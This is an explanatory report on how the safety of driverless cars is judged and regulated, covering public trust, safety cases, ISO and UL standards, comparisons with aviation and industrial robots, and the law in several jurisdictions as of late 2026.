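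People who never agreed to share the road with driverless cars can reasonably demand that the cars be safer than human drivers by some margin, even though any reduction in crashes would spare some people. Crash comparisons are uncertain, as the conflicting figures for San Francisco show, and a large measured advantage is more likely to hold up if the human baseline is wrong. If a fleet's measured advantage were only 10 percent, a modest error in the baseline could mean that the fleet was actually worse than human drivers.

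The demand still does harm if it delays cars that are somewhat safer. Stated demands may also differ from what people do. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that in the same survey, 55 percent said they were open to using robotaxis and 27 percent worried that the cars would be too cautious.

### How incidents move opinion

After several well-publicised crashes in 2018, including Uber's, the share of American drivers who told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63 to 73 percent within months (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says in ITS Digest's *Consumer Confidence in Fully Automated Self-Driving Vehicles Continues to Decline* that trust builds over time but erodes quickly.

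Recent incidents don't seem to have had the same effect. In two earlier waves of YouGov's survey, 26 percent and then 25 percent said they would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car. In May 2026, after the school-bus violations and the collision with a child in Santa Monica, 29 percent did. The rise is within the margin of error, but there is no sign of a fall. Residents of Austin, where many of the school-bus violations took place, were also more likely to call the vehicles safe (36 percent) than people in Dallas (25) or Houston (22), according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. That poll is weak evidence, because an advocacy group ran it and FOX 7 Austin gives no sample size.

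Opinion may have moved more in 2018 because people had fewer other impressions of the cars, or because someone died. How far it should move depends on what the incident reveals. If every car with the same software shares a fault, that is a good reason to trust that fleet less until it is fixed. It is a much weaker reason to distrust another company's cars, but the 2018 question covered every company's cars.

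### Explanations and displays

If people's trust doesn't match a car's performance, the car could give them more information. Many driverless cars have a screen that shows passengers the vehicles and pedestrians the car has detected, and JD Power's Lisa Boor says consumers need systems that clearly communicate what they are doing.

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses the word "assurance" for anything about a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. He found that researchers who design explanations had mostly treated trust informally, so it was unclear how well their designs would work in practice. A designer who only asks users whether they trust the system more can easily choose the wrong display.

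Suppose a Level 2 system handles 90 of 100 difficult situations correctly. The table shows how often a driver leaves the system in control with each of two hypothetical displays.

| Display | When the system is right | When it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reassuring | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Informative | 80% | 20% | 74% |

The reassuring display produces the most trust, but the driver lets eight of the ten errors through instead of six. With the informative display, the driver lets two through. Researchers have to include situations in which the system fails and record what drivers do to tell the two displays apart.

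An informative display is hard to build for the same reason networks are hard to monitor. A pedestrian the network misses will also be missing from the screen. A passenger who happens to look up might notice the omission, but the pedestrian can't see the screen and so can't use it to find out that the network missed them.

### Why the National Academies don't ask for broad trust

The National Academies committee declined to advocate broad trust in safety-critical systems with machine learning, although companies and governments often treat low public trust as an obstacle to remove. Much of the committee's reasoning concerns evidence that doesn't exist yet. It found that government guidance on AI can't by itself meet the strict requirements of such systems. In lower-risk fields, people commonly accept demonstrations or testimonials as grounds for confidence. The committee considers such evidence,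 which would include a pleasant robotaxi ride, unsuitable where a failure could injure someone.

Trust that was justified at release can also become misplaced, because a learned model's performance may degrade as its surroundings change. The committee therefore wants continuous monitoring and periodic checks by auditors. It also wants an independent body to analyse the causes of incidents and near misses and publish its findings regularly, as is done now with crash-test results. To prevent overconfidence, it recommends teaching the public about the limits of machine learning.

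Broad trust in driverless cars would cover Waymo on city streets, Waymo on freeways and companies that publish no mileage at all, and the evidence for these is very different. A campaign that raised everyone's trust by 20 points might correct some people's distrust of Waymo on city streets while creating overtrust in the other two. Publishing results for each company and type of road would let people trust some of these services more and others less.

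## Safety cases, standards and outside audits

Publishing a useful result for one company on one type of road requires combining very different kinds of evidence, such as a detector's test score, a proof about braking, 13,000 simulated scenarios and a crash rate. A safety case is a structured argument that uses this evidence to conclude that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

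### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this software version is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver on the surface streets of Phoenix". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until a test, a proof or a driving record can support each one. They also give an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

Reviewers then look for reasons to doubt each step. A video of the car failing to detect a pedestrian directly contradicts a claim. Wrong labels in the test data undermine the evidence. Even if every label is right, the images may all come from summer, in which case they don't support a claim about the whole year. This last kind of doubt is easy to miss because every document in the file can be accurate.

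The more claims a safety argument depends on, the more ways it can fail. If it depends on six claims, and engineers are 95 percent sure of each for unrelated reasons, they can be only about 74 percent sure that all six are true. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that even components that engineers have verified individually can form an unsafe system if they rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, one team might show that a car detects pedestrians in time at 50 km/h, while another lets it drive at 65 km/h.

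### Does the car detect pedestrians well enough?

One branch of the safety case for a hypothetical car claims that it detects pedestrians well enough in its operational design domain (ODD), which is a city's streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow.

The claim that a car detects pedestrians "well enough" has to specify how often it may detect them too late, and what counts as too late. Suppose the developer allows one serious injury from a late detection per 20 million miles. If the car meets 10 pedestrians per mile and 1 in 20 is in its path, it has 10 million such encounters over that distance. If one late detection in ten ends in a serious injury, the car may detect 10 of those 10 million people too late, or one in a million. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so at that speed a detection is late if the person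 is less than 23 metres away.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 23 metres is early enough | Braking tests | Wet roads, or a child who runs into the path |
| The test data represent the pedestrians in the ODD | Recordings from many streets, seasons and hours | Nobody can list everything that matters |
| The car detects all but one in a million in time | Tests on whole sequences of images | People whom no sensor recorded are missing from the test |
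| Lidar and the runtime monitor catch what the camera network misses | Tests of how often they fail together | Heavy rain affects all of them |
| The car notices when it leaves the ODD | Tests of its fog and snow detection | That detector makes errors of its own |
| The cars on the road run the tested software | Update records | A small change had a large effect |

The claim about the test data is probably the weakest part of the argument. By the formula for tests without failures, 3 million encounters with no late detection would support the one-in-a-million claim at 95 percent confidence. Suppose 1 percent of them, or 30,000, were on rainy nights. Those encounters alone show only that the car is late to detect fewer than 1 person in 10,000 on such nights. If rainy nights also make up 1 percent of real encounters, late detections on those nights alone could reach the limit of one in a million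 encounters overall.

The developer can record more rainy nights, but it can't deliberately record conditions it hasn't thought of. Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in varied real conditions instead of on a test track, so that details nobody specified get into the data by chance. This reduces the doubt, and a developer writing an honest safety case would record how much remains.

### What "safe enough" means

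Even a flawless argument needs a defensible top claim, and developers and lawmakers have proposed several.

The simplest safety claim for self-driving cars is that they crash less often than human drivers overall. Researchers can measure this, as they have for Waymo, but the human average includes drunk drivers, and an overall improvement can hide harm to some groups of people.

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from the car industry's standards. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. This definition covers known hazards that hardly affect a crash rate, such as passing a stopped school bus. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what society accepts, and at present the developer usually does.

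The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, but nobody keeps crash records for such drivers as a group, so developers need to model one, as Waymo does with its attentive reference driver.

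New UN rules contain nearly the same phrase, and not all carmakers like it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, raised concerns about it in comments that asked for requirements that officials can assess and verify. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, with no approach presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard by comparing their systems with quite different imaginary drivers.

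Another criterion is that no group of road users ends up worse off. The table shows how a fleet can meet the first criterion but fail this one. The numbers are invented counts of serious injuries per 500 million miles.

| Group | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 25 | 64% fewer |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 15 | 25% fewer |
| Cyclists | 10 | 16 | 60% more |
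| Everyone | 100 | 56 | 44% fewer |

Cyclists in this city have a strong complaint, because they bear a new risk while most of the benefit goes to people in cars. The harm would also be hard to detect. After 100 million miles, the fleet would have about three serious cyclist injuries, compared with two for human drivers. Even after 500 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous to cyclists as human drivers would have 16 or more injuries by chance about 5 percent of the time. The overall improvement would be obvious long before then.

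The criterion is too strict as an absolute veto. Banning this fleet would spare six cyclists but lead to injuries for 50 other people. Reviewers could also keep dividing the public into smaller groups until one of them did worse by chance. The criterion works better as a trigger for action. The developer could keep the cars off streets with busy cycle lanes until it had fixed the cause, which would preserve most of the benefit.

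### The cost of waiting

Every extra demand on a safety case takes time, and RAND researchers have modelled how such a delay might affect road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across hundreds of modelled futures, waiting never saved lives in the long run. At best it made little difference, and in many futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Slightly safer cars save some lives immediately, and if they improve through driving, releasing them early also makes them much safer sooner.

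Critics, including Philip Koopman, object that this assumes the cars are already safer. The formula in RAND's own earlier study implies that it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 10 percent reduction in deaths with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Uncertainty about how safe the cars are at release can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its cars would cause 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, and a 40 percent chance that they would cause 30 percent more. On average, releasing them would raise deaths per mile by 6 percent. Later improvements might still make up for this, but only if the public tolerates the early deaths and regulators don't ban the cars. Governments also have other ways to save lives in the meantime, such as automatic emergency braking and lower speed limits.

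RAND's modelling is a good argument against waiting for near perfection, but only once there is solid evidence of a modest benefit. The argument is therefore stronger today for Waymo on surface streets than it was for any company in 2017.

### What the standards ask

Four standards cover most of what car developers have to show. Each deals with a different reason a car might drive through a stop sign.

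ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a faulty chip that corrupts the camera image. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The grade determines how strict development and testing must be. Grading by driver control doesn't suit a Level 4 car, which has no driver. The standard's software tests are also a poor fit for neural networks. In ordinary code, engineers check that their tests have run every branch, since an untested branch could hide a mistake. But a typical image network does the same arithmetic on every image, so a test with a single photograph can run all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

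A car can also miss the sign when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers such failures under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. The network has a weakness because its training data included no such signs. When the car meets one, the network misreads it and the car may fail to stop. No hazard follows if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop. The standard requires developers to keep monitoring the cars in use and to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Showing this is especially hard with a deep network.

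ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, applies these ideas to AI components. It covers safety requirements for the model, the full life cycle of the data sets, and the argument that the trained model meets its requirements. It fits deep learning much better than its predecessors and gives engineers a place to record that the training data contained no such signs. Engineers must still justify how much data is enough.

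UL 4600 covers the complete vehicle and requires a safety case. Koopman led the work on its first draft. The standard lists many topics that a developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, including maintenance, remote assistance and pedestrians who behave strangely. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark, so it can accommodate new technology, but two developers can follow it and produce safety cases of very different strength.

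All four require evidence that researchers often can't yet produce. The National Academies observe that most machine-learning research evaluates a model's accuracy, while methods for evaluating a complete system in its real setting barely exist. The committee distinguishes three abilities: performing well in expected conditions, coping with slightly abnormal ones and recovering from unexpected ones. Researchers have worked mainly on the first, recently started on the second and largely ignored the third, which matters most on an open road.

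### Aircraft and robots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with machine learning systems that leave a person in charge, whereas carmakers gave deep networks one of the hardest tasks, interpreting a city street. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists a crew or works in a team with it, and defers more independent systems until later.

Ordinary flight software needs a documented link from every requirement to the code that fulfils it. Since nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters in a network, EASA proposes "learning assurance" instead. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data cover them, control the training process and test whether the trained model generalises. The standards bodies SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE have been working on a similar joint process standard. It concentrates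 on models that stop learning before they enter service, so that the model in flight is the same one engineers examined.

Caution is easier in aviation because aircraft follow assigned routes with trained crews. Aviation's outside checks can still fail. The US regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software with no machine learning acted on faulty sensor readings.

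Factories solve much of the problem by keeping the learned component away from the safety function. Under the ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots, a robot can work beside people if it limits the force of any contact or keeps a protective distance. In simplified form, the distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + m

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r its reaction time, t_s its stopping time, d_s its stopping distance and m a margin for measurement errors. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, a 20-centimetre margin gives a distance of about 1.1 metres. A scanner can enforce this without recognising a person, so the network that plans the robot's movements may make mistakes without hurting anyone.

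A car can't copy this fully, because a city street doesn't leave enough room to stop for everyone who might step off the kerb. Robots that work outside factories have the same problem. For machines that do rely on learning for safety, the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Whether a network that no longer learns after release counts as self-evolving is open to debate, and developers who want to avoid the assessment have an incentive to say it doesn't.

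### The law in late 2026

The main legal systems differ most in who has to see the evidence before a driverless car carries the public.

| Place | Evidence before release | Who must see it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that apply the new UN regulation | Safety case, safety management system and tests | A national approval authority | Expected to take effect in January 2027 |
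| United States, federal level | Nothing specific to automated driving | Nobody | Strategy and proposals |
| California | Test miles and a safety case | The state's DMV | In force, with some parts still to come |
| Great Britain | Proof that the vehicle meets the Act's self-driving standard | The government | Detailed rules still to come |
| China | National requirements for Levels 3 and 4 | The industry ministry, which approves vehicle models | Ministry still drafting the standards |

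The UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle that one member country approves can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1998 treaty, which includes the United States and China, has no such mutual recognition, and each country decides whether to turn the text into law. The 1958 version isn't final either, because members have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). It will not take effect if more than a fifth of them do, which means at least 13 of the 62 members.

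The regulation relies more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks, as session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explain. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says regulators will audit whether the developer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulator they use. This approach suits deep learning, since developers could train a network to pass any fixed test, but its result depends on whether officials have the skill and time to find weaknesses in a very long document.

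American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers how well an ADS drives. NHTSA has investigated and recalled cars after release, and in July 2026 it wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. In September the Department of Transportation published a strategy that promises a first step towards performance standards for automated driving but creates no binding duties, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to have a safety case.

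California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules adopted in April. Before applying to deploy ordinary cars commercially, a developer must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without one, and prepare a structured safety case. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. At the human crash rate in the areas where Waymo operates, 50,000 miles would produce an average of 0.19 injury crashes, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15 percent chance of covering that distance without one. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case. Heavy lorries must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. The Teamsters union is suing over the decision to allow driverless lorries at all, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

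Since 1 July, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) notes that the law sets no specific penalty for repeated notices. The notices are useful mainly as a record that the DMV can use when it decides whether to restrict a fleet.

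The DMV's powers have also become more flexible. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. Now it can limit how many cars a company runs, and the hours, weather and types of road in which they drive. November's ban on Waymo's freeway driving was a limit on road type. Companies must also report their total mileage and every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane. If the DMV publishes those figures, researchers could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, at least in California. From July 2028, a separate law will let local governments penalise companies for blocking emergency crews. It applies after 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block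 first responders* (2026).

Britain has the most complete law on paper. Besides setting out safety principles, the 2024 Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and draw lessons from them, and makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. But Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes that the government still has to develop the secondary legislation and guidance, and it has been aiming for the second half of 2027. In China, Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the ministry is preparing mandatory standards that add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 to the UN text.

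### Developers who judge their own cases

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them want to conclude that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence, and that they find more faults when they try to show it is unsafe.

The best-known example of a failed safety case is the one for the British air force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had already written a safety case for the fleet, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. QinetiQ had not corrected this. Reviewers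 could make the same mistake about the next software version of a self-driving fleet with a very good crash record.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) sets out how Waymo argues for the absence of unreasonable risk. It divides hazards into those arising from the car's hardware and software design, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Waymo sets criteria for each group and checks each new release against them using simulation, track tests, road data and engineering analysis. Under the approach the paper describes, engineers must also revise the safety case as they learn from the cars' operation on the road.

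Waymo has published its approach to safety cases, which is more than most competitors have published and lets outsiders criticise the method. But it has not published the full case, so nobody outside the company can look up what it claimed about school buses before the August 2025 release, which evidence supported the claim or who accepted the remaining doubt. Waymo also decides for itself when a release meets its criteria.

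Waymo and other defenders of the approach reasonably reply that the people who built the system know most about how it can fail, so it makes sense for them to write the case and for outsiders to check it. Waymo says that auditors, including the testing company TÜV SÜD, have examined parts of its safety programme. Auditors can find missing steps, such as a hazard that nobody followed up, but confirming that a company has a sound process for judging releases doesn't show that its latest judgement was right. The company also usually pays the auditor and agrees the scope. An audit would be more convincing if the auditor could choose which claims to attack, rerun some tests on data that the developer hadn't seen and publish the result.

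Published data provide a check that doesn't depend on the auditor's skill, as the IIHS study of Waymo's crashes showed. No such check is possible for encounters with school buses or roadworks until Waymo publishes how many its cars handle correctly.

Safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 also requires, address this gap by attaching a measurable limit to individual claims in the case. Suppose the claim is that the cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet meets 2,000 such buses a week. If the claim is true, the cars should average no more than one violation every five weeks, and three or more would happen by chance in only about 1 week in 900. That many in a week would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt and the crash rate was excellent. The developer can decide before release how it would respond,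 for example by keeping the cars away from schools until it finds the cause.

An indicator works only if somebody counts the failures. A car that doesn't recognise a school bus won't record that it has passed one illegally, so the developer's logs could show no violations even when the claim is false. In Austin, the school district counted illegal passes that the crash statistics had not shown. California's new police notices could reveal violations of other traffic laws in the same way, provided that companies have to compare them with the claims in their safety cases.
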